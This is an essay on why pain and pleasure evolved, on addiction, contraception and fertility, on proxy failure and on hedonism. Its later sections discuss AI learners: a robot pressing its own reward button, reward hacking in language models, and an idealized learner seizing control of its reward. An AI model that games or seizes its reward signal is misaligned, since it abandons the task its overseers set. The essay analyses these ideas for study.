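If responding to a warning loses an animal 1 unit and the harm it prevents would lose it 100, responding is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. If a certain kind of twinge means real trouble 2% of the time, an animal that rests its leg after each of 100 twinges loses 100 units in time and avoids 200 in harm on average, even though about 98 of the rests were unnecessary.

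There may be another reason to keep pain outside voluntary control. With the same numbers, an animal has a 36% chance of experiencing 50 such false alarms in a row. It might then reasonably conclude that the alarm was useless and, if it could, switch it off. Brand's patients may have been in this position, since gripping a tool too hard once usually does no lasting damage.

The principle does not justify every pain. The threshold is 1% only because the response involves such a small loss. If the response meant a month in bed, a loss of 50, the chance of harm would have to exceed 50%. A pain that disables someone for years may well do more harm than any injury it could prevent, so chronic pain needs another explanation, such as a fault in the system.

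Nor does the inequality say anything about feeling. Kolodny and colleagues object that one could connect a smoke alarm directly to an evacuation order.

### Whether the feeling does any work

Their example is a self-driving car whose reward function gives great weight to avoiding danger. The car could learn to avoid collisions without feeling anything. Engineers could presumably also stop its planning software from changing the reward function, which would provide the check that Gwern describes. *Phenomenal consciousness* quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's general point that, as far as anybody knows, our minds could do everything "just as well if they weren't conscious".

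Gwern doesn't answer this objection. He says the motivation in pain is its felt quality, just as an itch is both a sensation and an urge to scratch. If so, anything with the right kind of motivation would feel pain, but he doesn't argue that the car has this motivation or explain what the car lacks.

Moncoucy and colleagues propose that feelings evolved to inform an animal, roughly and indirectly, about what helps or harms its fitness. The unpleasantness of a burn gives the rest of the mind a reason to avoid repeating the accident. This is close to Dickinson and Balleine's idea that pleasure and displeasure connect bodily reactions to planning. Moncoucy and colleagues concede that an unconscious system could in principle do the same job. But they reply that people also seek experiences for their own sake, such as the thrill of parachuting off a cliff, and that we cannot fully explain such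 behaviour without mentioning how it feels.

This is a good reason to think that feelings matter to people once they have them. But it does not explain why the first animals to learn from damage would have needed to feel pain, since they could not have been seeking thrills before any animal could feel them.

They also cite experiments by Skora and colleagues, which suggest that people cannot learn to respond to a visual cue for reward or punishment unless they are conscious of the cue. However, being aware of the cue is different from feeling the reward that follows it, so the experiments do not show that a reward has to be felt.

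### Pain as the price of acting

Kolodny and colleagues offer a different answer, based on the theory of honest signalling. A peacock's long tail is a burden that weak males cannot sustain, so a peahen can rely on it as a sign of quality. Kolodny and colleagues propose that something similar happens inside the brain. Different processes, which they call actors, each promote a course of action and compete for control of the body. An actor that wrongly predicts success could do a lot of damage, so in their theory each one must bear a burden, in the form of pain, before it can act.

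When someone reaches into a bramble bush for blackberries, the scratches favour pulling back, but an actor in the brain that is confident of getting the fruit can keep the hand reaching. Afterwards, the brain compares the result with the original confidence and the damage. Success makes that actor more likely to control behaviour next time, and failure makes it less likely.

For example, suppose an actor uses 1 unit of its reserve on each attempt and receives 2 if it succeeds. An actor that succeeds 70% of the time gains 0.4 units per attempt on average, while one that succeeds 30% of the time loses 0.4. If both start with 4 units, the less successful actor will run out after ten attempts on average, while the other has only about a 3% chance of ever running out. These numbers are not from the paper, but they illustrate how deducting the same amount for every attempt can eliminate overconfident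 actors without anyone measuring their confidence directly.

Kolodny and colleagues suggest that the actors correspond to loops connecting the cortex with the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions. They predict that these loops keep a record of confidence, separate from reward, which pain lowers and good outcomes restore. They also predict that artificial learners with pain-like costs should outperform ordinary ones. Nobody has yet shown that the record exists.

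A more basic problem with the theory is that Kolodny and colleagues' objection to earlier explanations also applies to it. They reject those explanations because motivation, aversion and learning from mistakes could all work as mere information, but an actor's balance could too. A computer can deduct from a program's balance when it acts and stop it when the balance reaches zero, just as it can give the self-driving car a penalty for crashing.

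They consider two versions of this objection. The first is the question of why giving something up should feel like anything. Their answer relies on a separate theory that identifies conscious experience with certain patterns in how a system's state changes over time, so someone who doubts that theory has no reason to accept the answer. The second is the question of why pain should work better than directly suppressing the actor responsible for a mistake, and they reply, "It isn't necessarily." Painful competition may have evolved and then become impossible to escape, much as nestlings can get stuck in a wasteful contest of begging for food. This is possible, but it means that pain might not be the best design.

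### William James's match between feeling and benefit

William James argued that feelings must affect behaviour because they fit our needs so well. *The social origins of consciousness* quotes his observation that pleasures generally go with beneficial experiences and pains with harmful ones. If feelings had no effect on behaviour, he saw no reason why burning should not be delightful and breathing agony. If they do affect it, an animal that enjoyed suffocating might hold its head under water and die within minutes. Spencer had already argued that survivors tend to have feelings that suit their needs, and James took this fit as evidence that feelings influence what animals do.

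James's argument is compatible with Fodor's. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* distinguishes the view that most behaviour doesn't require consciousness from epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness is a by-product with no effects. James's argument counts only against epiphenomenalism. Pain could be what protects us even if an unfelt mechanism could protect a car, just as legs move an animal even though wheels can also move a body.

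An epiphenomenalist can reply that laws of nature connect each kind of brain process with a kind of feeling. If the processes that drive avoidance always produce unpleasant feelings, selection for avoidance would also produce those feelings, and they would match our needs without affecting anything. This reply is consistent, but the match would still depend on a coincidence in the laws, which could just as well have connected avoidance with delight. *Consciousness and its hard problems* similarly argues that if consciousness has no influence, the character of its contents has no evolutionary explanation.

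A simpler reply is that the feeling and the brain process are the same thing. If so, pain does whatever the process does, and it is no coincidence that it hurts, because hurting is being driven away from something in this way. This seems the best way to keep James's conclusion, but it leaves open which processes are felt. The withdrawal reflex moves a hand off the stove before any pain arrives, so driving avoidance cannot be enough to make a process hurt. The processes that hurt seem to be the ones that feed learning and planning, and nobody has yet explained why those are felt when the reflex is not.

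## Sex and drugs as cases where reward comes without its purpose

Pain protects an animal because it usually comes with damage. Similarly, sexual pleasure helped our ancestors leave descendants because it often came with a chance of conception. People can now have that pleasure without conceiving, and some drugs produce pleasure without food, sex or anything else that would have helped an ancestor.

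### Desire that does not track conception

An attractive face, a caress or the thought of a particular person can trigger sexual desire. The pleasure of sex comes mostly from arousal and touch. Neither the desire nor the pleasure depends on whether conception is possible, so people can still want and enjoy sex during pregnancy and after menopause. A photograph can also arouse people. Pinker points out that before photography, people could see an attractive body only by looking at a real one.

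Such a desire was enough to produce children without any wish for them. If each encounter independently has the 2% chance of a birth that Samuelson and Swinkels cite, a couple who have sex 100 times have an 87% chance of at least one birth, whether or not they want a child or know that sex leads to children. A contraceptive that made conception a hundred times less likely would cut that chance to about 2%, while their desire and pleasure could stay the same.

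### Why people have fewer children

According to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025), women had 2.2 children on average in 2024, down from about five in the 1960s. More than two thirds of people live in countries where the average is below 2.1, roughly what a population with low mortality needs to replace itself.

World fertility may also have fallen below replacement level. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that it is at most 2.19 in 2026, compared with the UN's figure of 2.23, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. They put replacement level at about 2.20, but acknowledge that such a small gap between that and their estimate could be measurement error.

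Contraception has spread over the same period. Modern methods had 871 million users in 2024, up from 552 million in 1994, according to a policy brief from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2025). Among women who wanted to avoid pregnancy, the share using a modern method rose from about 70% to 78%.

But contraception only gives people the means to have fewer children, and the number they want can change for other reasons. Parents with more education and paid work may give up more time and earnings to raise children, and richer parents may prefer to spend more on each child. Better child survival also reduces the number of births a family needs. A couple who want three children to grow up need four births on average if a quarter of children die, but about three if almost none do. The number of surviving children is the same, so not all of the fall in fertility is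 a loss of fitness.

Danish history suggests that the wish for smaller families can have a large effect even without modern contraception. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, cite a study of Danish twins born between 1870 and 1910, a period that covers the country's shift from large families to small ones. Even the youngest women were about 50 when the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, so couples must have relied on older methods, including abstinence. The pill made it much easier to limit births without giving up sex, but it can't have been what first made Danes want fewer children.

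Nobody has clearly separated the effects of these causes. Collins and Page say there is considerable debate about all of them, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that none of the explanations they examine, from housing costs to smartphones, is sufficient on its own.

### Whether people also want children

Most couples who use contraception stop at some point to conceive. If people wanted only sex, reliable contraception would have almost ended births wherever it was available. Couples' willingness to accept years of expense and lost sleep is better evidence of a separate desire for children than survey answers are.

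Surveys also suggest that many people want more children than they have. The United Nations reports this pattern in low-fertility countries, where people also tend to remain childless more often than they intended. Al Jazeera's *Money not infertility, UN report says* describes a survey in 14 countries by UNFPA, the UN's population fund, in which 39% of people said that financial limitations had prevented them from having a child. Answers like these are weaker evidence, because telling an interviewer that one would have liked another baby takes no effort or sacrifice.

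Birth rates are also a poor measure of the desire for children. UNFPA (2025) estimates that about half of all pregnancies are unintended and that about one in ten women cannot decide for themselves whether to use contraception. A woman's own sexual desire, or her partner's, therefore still leads to many unplanned births.

It is less clear whether the desire for children is a hard-wired goal. A baby's face or cry can trigger an innate response, but a couple deciding whether to conceive have no baby in front of them. They may have learned to want one from enjoying other people's children, or from growing up where everyone expected to become a parent. Collins and Page cite a study from 2000 which found that genetic differences accounted for between 24% and 76% of the variation in Americans' desires, ideals and expectations about family size. But as with other values, genes can influence the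 desire for children without specifying children as its object.

Our ancestors also had less use for a desire to have children. Wanting a child made little difference to whether one was born, because sex led to children anyway, but parents' love greatly improved a child's chances of survival. This would explain why love for one's own children seems so much more dependable than the wish to have them.

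### Whether selection is strengthening the desire

Once people can choose how many children to have, inherited differences in what they want can affect how many descendants they leave. In the Danish study, genetic differences accounted for almost none of the variation in women's fertility before the shift to small families, and for as much as 40 to 50% of it during the shift.

Collins and Page built a model of what should happen next. It starts from the fact that the average child comes from a larger family than the average woman has. If three women have 0, 2 and 4 children, they average 2, but the six children come from families that average 3.3. If children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have large or small families, fertility will rise. For each five-year period, the model gives

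next fertility = f + (h²/g)(θ − f)

where f is current fertility, θ is the average size of the family that children come from, h² is heritability and g is the number of five-year periods in a generation. Collins and Page set h² at 0.3 and g at 6.

They also assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of random events. With that distribution, θ is always 1 more than f. Apart from random variation, fertility therefore rises by 0.3/6, or 0.05, every five years, however low it starts. A country at 1.5 births per woman would return to 2.1 in 60 years.

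The model applies this rule only to countries that have finished the shift to small families. Collins and Page compared its results with those of the UN's method, which assumes that fertility in such countries settles around a long-term average.

| Median projection | UN method | With heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European fertility | 1.83 | 2.46 |
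| North American fertility | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population in 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

This has not happened so far. World fertility has already fallen to about the level that Collins and Page projected for the end of the century, and UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024* expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. An earlier forecast did worse. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012) proposed that a recent rise in fertility in developed countries was the start of a broad return to above-replacement levels. The United Nations now considers a return to 2.1 within 30 years very unlikely in countries with very low fertility.

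Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, argue that inheritance does not guarantee a recovery, partly because groups with large families are also having fewer children. Fertility fell in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined and in all 16 groups of Indian women. In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but completed family size fell by about 20% among both religious and other women between those born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

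The other reason is that many children of large families go on to have small families. Suppose women in a high-fertility group average 1.2 daughters, of whom 80% grow up to have equally large families. The group then produces only 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 successors per woman, so it shrinks unless outsiders join it. In Arenberg and colleagues' example, women in the rest of the population average 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom join the high-fertility group, but the whole population still eventually shrinks by about 1.3% per generation. Raising the high-fertility group's average from 1.2 daughters to 1.3 would be enough to make the population eventually grow by about 7% per generation.

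Selection is probably favouring whatever leads people to have more children under modern conditions. In one Danish sample, people with at least four siblings made up 8.8% of those born in 1968 and 1969 but had 15.1% of the group's children by the end of 1994. They were only about 26 by then, so this partly reflects having children early. The effect is small compared with recent cultural change. The model implies a rise of 0.3 births per generation, whereas world fertility fell by about 1.1 between 1990 and 2024, though partly in countries where the rule did not yet apply.

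Collins and Page accept that new ways of living could delay a recovery. They also leave open which traits selection would favour. It could favour a stronger desire for children or, as long as so many pregnancies are unintended, carelessness with contraception.

### Electrodes in the brain

Electrical stimulation of the brain separates reward from its purpose more directly. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University reported that rats would press a lever to send a weak electric current into their own brains. Rats with an electrode in the septal area, deep in the front of the brain, pressed hundreds of times an hour and almost stopped when the experimenters switched off the current. Pressing the lever brought them no food, water or mate. In later experiments, some rats that could get food for only an hour a day spent most of that hour pressing for stimulation and lost dangerous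 amounts of weight.

Lever-pressing shows only that the current strengthened behaviour, not that these sites are the "pleasure centres" many people called them. An animal can want something without liking it. In 1991, Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested this by stimulating the hypothalamus of rats, which made them eat eagerly. If the current made food more pleasant, the rats should have shown more of the facial reactions that go with liking a taste. They didn't, and sometimes showed more signs of disgust.

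The few human cases give mixed evidence about whether such stimulation is pleasant. In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a young man a button that stimulated his septal area, as part of an unethical attempt to change his sexual orientation. The man pressed it more than a thousand times in one three-hour session and protested when the researchers took it away. Heath reported that the man felt pleasure, warmth and sexual arousal. In the 1980s, doctors described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay centre deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She stimulated herself all day and neglected her family, but her erotic feelings came with anxiety. Some of the stimulation was probably pleasant, but how often a person or a rat presses is not a good measure of how much pleasure they feel.

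### What a drug bypasses

Food normally strengthens behaviour only if an animal finds it, tastes it and, to some extent, needs it. A drug can bypass all these conditions by acting on the brain's chemistry. Heroin activates receptors for the brain's own opioids, which Pinker describes as natural painkillers. Cocaine stops neurons from reabsorbing dopamine, so more of it stays active. Before people could purify and inject such chemicals, animals produced reward signals this strong mostly by doing things that had usually helped their ancestors.

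In 2004, the neuroscientist David Redish used the learning rule for the thirsty animal to explain how a drug could keep getting more attractive. With an ordinary reward, the error in that rule falls to zero as the animal learns. If dopamine carries this error and a drug raises dopamine directly, the error may never reach zero. Suppose a drink and a drug each give a reward of 1, but the drug adds 0.2 to the error and never lets it fall below 0.2. These are the learned values if the learning rate is 0.5:

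| | Drink | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 dose | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| After 3 doses | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| After 10 doses | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| After 20 doses | 1.00 | 2.75 |

In this model, every dose seems better than expected, so the drug's learned value keeps rising although the drug never gets any better. The model is probably too simple. If it were right, rats that already had one reliable signal for cocaine should readily learn a second. In 2007, Leigh Panlilio and colleagues found that such rats learned little about the second signal, as rats do with food. The model still shows how a chemical could distort learning without making the animal feel any better.

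### Rat tails in Hanoi

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) compares addiction with a wide range of other cases of what it calls proxy failure. In one case, French officials in Hanoi tried to get rid of the city's rats in 1902 by paying residents for dead ones, and later for tails alone. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but people soon noticed live, tailless rats in the streets, and some residents were breeding rats for the money. When the payments ended, the breeders let their rats go.

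John and colleagues describe such cases in terms of a regulator, here the colonial government, with a goal, fewer rats. The regulator rewards or selects agents, the residents, according to a proxy, the number of tails. Because the proxy is imperfect, people can increase it without advancing the goal, and the payments encourage them to find ways to do so. John and colleagues argue that this pressure arises whenever a regulator in a complex system relies on an imperfect proxy, and that the proxy and the goal then diverge unless something counteracts it. This can happen without anyone cheating on purpose, and the failure may be only partial.

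In addiction, bursts of dopamine are the proxy, learning is the goal, and the brain's representations of plans and habits are the agents. Taking a drug produces the bursts, so the brain strengthens the plan to take it, much as officials offering a bounty on rats paid for tails cut from live ones.

Contraception fits this scheme less well if we treat natural selection as the regulator. The officials in Hanoi kept paying for tails, but selection has always acted on descendants rather than pleasure. A person who has a lot of sex but no children passes on no genes directly, however much she enjoys it. The proxy is in the brain, which cannot determine from the pleasure of sex whether a child will follow.

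In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, George Ainslie (2024) replies to John and colleagues that natural selection is too slow to keep reward tied to fitness. Selection has spread a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations, but such corrections take generations. In the meantime, what people pursue has to depend on reward, whose connection with fitness is historical. Ainslie notes that reward and fitness can even conflict, since birth control makes people better off but reduces how many children they have.

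If all goals depend on reward, something else must distinguish an addiction from an ordinary enthusiasm. Ainslie proposes that the preference for an addictive reward is temporary. One cause could be a surge of appetite that people fail to anticipate. Another is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over the first short delay and more gradually after that. In a common version,

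value now = size of reward / (1 + k × delay)

Suppose k is 2 per day and a drinker can choose between a drinking session worth 10 and feeling well the next day, worth 20.

| When the drinker considers the choice | Value of drinking | Value of feeling well |
|---|---|---|
| Two days before | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| One day before | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| With the bottle open | 10.0 | 6.7 |

The drinker sincerely plans to stay sober, drinks anyway, and would make the same plan the next week. The discount factor γ in the learning rule could not produce this reversal, because each extra day of waiting reduces the value of both options by the same proportion.

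Ainslie's criterion works well for people who keep trying to quit, but less well for a contented smoker who has never wanted to stop and whom most doctors would still consider addicted. Drugs and contraception both defeat the purpose for which reward evolved, but the criterion does separate them. Addiction regularly defeats the person's own plans, whereas couples usually decide to use contraception in advance and are glad of it afterwards.

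### Whether pleasure is better guarded than suffering

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that natural selection has blocked many easy ways to feel pleasure but not the easy ways to suffer. This could be why a lastingly wonderful life is harder to imagine than a lastingly terrible one. We get bored with repeated joys, and many people dislike the idea of joy that isn't real or meaningful, but misery stays bad even when it never varies.

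Christiano starts from two possible errors in a reward function. If it gives too little reward for something harmless, the learner avoids that thing and usually loses little. If it gives too much reward for something useless, the learner seeks it out again and again, so even a rare error can ruin the learner's life. Selection would therefore have been strongest against false pleasures, with boredom as one result.

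Setting a reward too high can do much more harm than setting it too low. Suppose an animal chooses among ten activities, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units of fitness, and always picks the one with the highest reward. If the reward for a random activity is mistakenly very low, the animal loses fitness only if that activity was the best, and then it loses 1 unit by picking the second best. The average loss is 0.1 units. If the reward for a random activity is mistakenly very high, the animal always picks that activity and gets 5.5 units on average instead of 10, a loss of 4.5. With only two activities, the average loss would be the same for both mistakes. Christiano's argument therefore depends on animals having many alternatives. It fails when they have none, since an animal that found all food disgusting would starve.

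The evidence is mixed on whether selection removes easy ways to get reward without its purpose. Injected drugs and brain electrodes fit this idea, because our ancestors didn't have them and selection couldn't act on their use. Masturbation is harder to explain. It is an old and easy way to get sexual pleasure without conception, and it is common among people and other primates. Selection may have left it in place because it takes little time or energy, which suggests that how much a false pleasure reduces fitness matters more than how easy it is to get.

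Boredom is weak evidence for the theory, because fading rewards can also encourage exploration or allow finer distinctions with a limited signal. People also get used to some misfortunes, just as they get used to rewards.

Selection has also put some limits on suffering. The brain can suppress pain during a fight, for example. But once pain is bad enough to stop an animal doing whatever caused it, more pain may make no difference, so there would be little selection pressure for an upper limit. Christiano's argument plausibly explains why reliable pleasures are hard to find, but it doesn't establish how intense pleasure or suffering can be, which depends on how reward signals relate to experience.

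### Whether a hard-wired goal would have done better

A hard-wired goal of having sex would have worked no better than pleasure in sex, because sex with contraception would still satisfy it. A goal of raising a child would have kept people reproducing, though an adopted child could satisfy it. Neither sex with contraception nor adoption would satisfy a goal of leaving genetic descendants, but that goal would have been almost useless to ancestors who did not know which acts led to descendants.

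The desire for children is the closest thing people have to such a goal, whether or not it is hard-wired. It seems to be a large part of why people still have children where contraception is reliable. But many people with that desire stop at one or two children, even when they could raise more. For most of human history, the desire for sex led to many births whether or not people wanted children, so selection had little opportunity to make the desire for children strong enough to sustain reproduction on its own.

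A hard-wired goal would have a clearer advantage against drugs. An animal that wanted water in its body for its own sake would have no use for a chemical that only felt like drinking. A drug could still mislead it by acting on the sensors that measure its body fluids, but would interfere with only that goal. A chemical that acts on a shared reward signal can compete with food, sex and company at once.

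The advantage shrinks if the animal has to weigh its goals against each other. Ainslie accepts brain-imaging evidence that human motives compete in a common currency. A drug that acted on that currency could make taking more of the drug a higher priority, whatever the animal's other goals. Almost anything can come to trigger a shared signal, which makes the signal vulnerable but also lets a person learn to love a food that none of her ancestors tasted.

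## Whether a learner wants the reward or the things that earned it

A person who has learned to love a food that none of her ancestors tasted may want the food itself or the pleasure of eating it. If she aims at the pleasure, which is her reward, the food is only a means. But reward could also have led her to want food, friends and other things for themselves, without becoming one of her aims. Either way, she will seek out whatever has rewarded her before, so we can tell the difference from her behaviour only when she can have the reward without its usual source, or the source without the reward.

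### Pleasures that need a desire first

In sermons published in 1726, the English clergyman and philosopher Joseph Butler attacked the idea that people aim only at pleasure. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, quotes his claim that the pleasure of getting things depends on a "prior suitableness between the object and the passion". A football supporter, for example, is delighted when her team wins because she wanted it to win. Someone who doesn't care about the result gets no pleasure from it. The desire for the win has to come first, so it can't just be a desire for the pleasure that follows.

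A hedonist can reply that the desire for the win is a means to pleasure. A lonely man, for example, might take up football because he has noticed how much supporters enjoy themselves. But if he wants his team to win only because winning will please him, and winning will please him only because he wants it, neither the desire nor the pleasure can begin. His wish for pleasure explains why he bought a ticket, but a late goal won't thrill him unless he starts to care about the score.

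Butler's argument does not cover every pleasure, since a baby can enjoy its first taste of sugar without ever having wanted sugar. The argument is good evidence that some desires aim at things other than pleasure, but it does not show where those desires come from.

### The monk who goes on wanting

Garson thinks terminal desires, in which we want something for its own sake, come from pleasure. He separates two theories that are both called hedonism. Inferential hedonism, which is what philosophers usually mean by psychological hedonism, holds that a person wants anything other than pleasure only because she believes it will bring her pleasure. Reinforcement hedonism holds that she can have terminal desires for anything, but that they last only because she associates them with pleasure. A mother could want her child's welfare for its own sake, like the altruistic parent in Sober and Wilson's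 argument, and reinforcement hedonism could still be true of her. On that theory, her desire would soon disappear if it stopped bringing her any pleasure.

Garson compares this to natural selection. A person has desires, some perhaps inborn and others acquired. Pleasure preserves some of these desires, and the rest die out. The desires don't have to be about pleasure, just as animals don't have to want descendants.

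A monk who wants sex all his life and never has it seems to be a counterexample, because he has never had the pleasure of satisfying the desire. Garson answers that the monk enjoys imagining sex, and that this is enough to sustain the desire. He explains revenge in the same way. Someone can want revenge because they enjoy imagining it, even if they know that taking it would probably be no fun. This poses a difficulty for inferential hedonism, on which they must believe that revenge will bring them pleasure.

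The monk's case also suggests a problem for Garson. Under his theory, the monk's desire should fade if imagining sex brings him only guilt and dread, yet people struggle for years with desires that torment them. Garson could reply that some pleasure is always mixed in with the torment, but that would make his theory hard to test.

Garson admits that he has no argument that only pleasure can sustain a terminal desire, and he thinks this is probably the strongest objection to his theory. He also accepts that the theory would face a problem if a single brain process caused both the pleasure and the strengthening of the desire, because the pleasure would not be what strengthened the desire. The rats ate eagerly under brain stimulation without any sign of liking the food more, which makes this a serious worry. Garson replies that nobody has yet found a person who strongly wants something while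 expecting no pleasure from it.

His best evidence is Dickinson's experiments with rats and sugar solution. He concedes that an inferential hedonist could explain them too, but the timing of the anti-nausea drug's effect favours his view. It suggests that the rats' reaction to the taste changed what they wanted, and that they then pressed the lever without consulting their feelings. This supports the claim that pleasure shapes many desires, but gives much weaker support to the claim that only pleasure can shape them.

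### Turner's pizza and the robot's button

Alex Turner made a similar case about artificial learners in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". He argued that in many learning algorithms, reward strengthens whatever thoughts and decisions led up to it. He was objecting to the common textbook description of a learner as trying to maximize its reward.

In his example, someone goes out for pizza with friends. The taste produces a reward signal, which strengthens the thoughts that led her there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "my friends are good company." If she wasn't thinking about reward, the signal had no thought about reward to strengthen.

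Turner also imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot learns to notice rubbish and pick it up. Later it finds out about the button and could press it itself. Turner sees no reason why it would want to, because its training strengthened thoughts about rubbish. It even has a reason not to, since pressing the button would train it to press the button again, and the rubbish would stay on the floor.

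Turner argues that although training favours learners that get a lot of reward, it need not favour learners that want reward. He compares this to natural selection, which favours fitness and yet did not produce animals that aim at fitness. He adds that training just as strongly favours anything that reliably accompanies reward. If a learner gets its reward by reaching the only red object in a maze, wanting red objects serves it as well as wanting reward.

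This reply works as long as reward and its usual sources coincide. If the trainer moves the reward to a blue object, a learner that wants reward and notices the change will switch sooner than one that wants the old source. Further training would then favour wanting reward. The outcome therefore depends a lot on how often reward is separated from its usual sources, and on what the learner already values by then.

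### Which thought gets the credit

In the late 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin paired a noise with an electric shock until rats feared the noise. He then presented the noise and a light together, followed by the same shock. When he later presented the light alone, these rats showed little fear of it, although rats that had heard the noise and seen the light together from the start did fear the light. Psychologists call this blocking. The noise already predicted the shock for the first group, so the light gave them no new information.

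The usual explanation relies on the same rule as the example of the spider in the garden, in which everything the learner has in mind contributes to a single prediction:

change in each value = α × (reward − total prediction)

Suppose that cake reliably gives a reward of 1, and that a learner has eaten enough of it for the value of "cake" to reach 1. The learner then forms a new concept, "my reward signal", which comes to mind whenever the learner is about to eat cake. The predicted reward is the sum of the two concepts' values, 1 + 0 = 1. This equals the actual reward, so the error is 0 and "my reward signal" gains no value, however much more cake the learner eats.

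The result is different if the learner has a different history. In these examples, α is 0.5.

| What the learner goes through | Final value of "cake" | Final value of "my reward signal" |
|---|---|---|
| Learns about cake first, then has both in mind | 1 | 0 |
| Has both in mind from the first cake | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learns to value "my reward signal" first, then meets cake | 0 | 1 |
| Learns about cake first, then has both in mind while the reward rises to 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

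Turner used to argue that a learner would have to start wanting reward early in training, before it could know what reward was. He withdraws this argument in *2025 Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, because a language model has already read about reward before reward training begins. Such a model could be closer to the third row of the table than the first.

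The thought of reward can also end up with a higher value than the thought of cake after a late start, if cake becomes unreliable. Suppose every other cake is stale and gives no reward. The learner can tell which cakes are good, so "my reward signal" comes to mind only before a good one. "Cake" starts at 1 and "my reward signal" at 0. The first stale cake lowers the value of "cake" to 0.5. The next cake is good and gives a reward of 1, but the learner predicted 0.5, so both values rise by 0.25.

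| After this many pairs of cakes (one stale, one good) | "Cake" | "My reward signal" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

By the third pair, the thought of reward has gained more value than the thought of cake. But "fresh cake" would distinguish the good cakes from the stale ones equally well, and a learner would probably notice the smell of fresh cake before it had a theory about its own reward signal. "Fresh cake" would then gain the value and again block "my reward signal" from gaining it. The thought of reward gains the most value only where it predicts reward better than anything else the learner has noticed. Even when a drug produces reward directly, the learner may end up wanting the drug, because it was thinking of the drug.

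Blocking therefore explains how a learner could know all about its reward signal and not care about it. This explanation fits people less well, because children know what it is to feel good long before they hear of dopamine, and perhaps before they value many of the things they will love as adults. The second row of the table, where the value is shared, may describe people better. Turner suspects that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He takes this to mean that people usually want pleasure for its own sake, but only fairly weakly.

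### A learner that can foresee its own reward

The strongest reply to Turner is that blocking protects only a learner that acts on stored values. Suppose the robot has a stored value of 1 for putting away rubbish and 0 for pressing the button, which it has never tried. It also has an accurate model of the world that predicts a reward of 10 for pressing the button. If it chooses by stored value, it will keep putting away rubbish. If it chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward, it will press the button at the first opportunity, even though no earlier reward has reinforced doing so.

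The forum question *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target* describes a dispute in which Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Turner has since clarified that his essay was about algorithms that learn which actions to take without planning through a model of the world. He accepts that an idealized learner defined as maximizing reward would seize control of its reward, but he doubts that real learners will resemble it.

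People plan, but they don't seem to judge their plans purely by the reward they predict. Steven Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, yet he feels more or less indifferent about taking it. Reading about it has changed his predictions but not what he wants, whereas a first dose might change both. The rats that rushed to the metal stick when they first needed salt show that a brain can change how much it values some things before any new experience of them. But the rats probably foresaw a taste, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they had any idea of reward as such.

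One commenter on Turner's later essay thinks many people would stimulate their own reward systems if they could do it reliably. On this view, most people avoid drugs because drugs are a bad way to get reward over a lifetime. This is a fair challenge, because drugs can destroy health, money and friendships, so even a perfect hedonist might refuse them. A better test would offer people lasting pleasure without these harms.

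### Offering people the machine

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined being offered the use of an "experience machine". It gives its users whatever experiences they like, such as writing a great poem or being loved, and they don't remember that a machine is producing them. Someone who wanted only pleasure and trusted the machine should get in.

Most people say they wouldn't enter the experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants refused in a study that Dan Weijers published in 2014, and 71% refused a shorter version that Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested in 2018. But Niskanen Center's *Choosing the experience machine* quotes a philosophy professor who reported in 2021 that all but one of her students wanted to enter for life.

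The reasons people give can make a refusal hard to interpret. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study had rejected part of the scenario, for instance because they worried that the machine would break down. The other refusers still made up about 55% of all participants, compared with the 16% who didn't refuse.

In 2010, Felipe De Brigard tested a different explanation, that people simply prefer the life they already have. He told philosophy students that they had been living in a machine all along and asked whether they wanted to leave. Weijers (2018) writes in *Experience Machine Experiments* that 24 students were given each version of the story, and The Chronicle of Higher Education reports their answers.

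| What the students heard about their real life | Share who chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

If people turn down the machine because they value reality, most of them should also want to return to it. De Brigard attributes the difference to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he adds aversion to risk. But with only 24 students, a result of 54% is compatible with a true figure between about 35% and 72%. The Monaco version is also puzzling for a hedonist, since half of the students turned down what sounds like a more enjoyable life.

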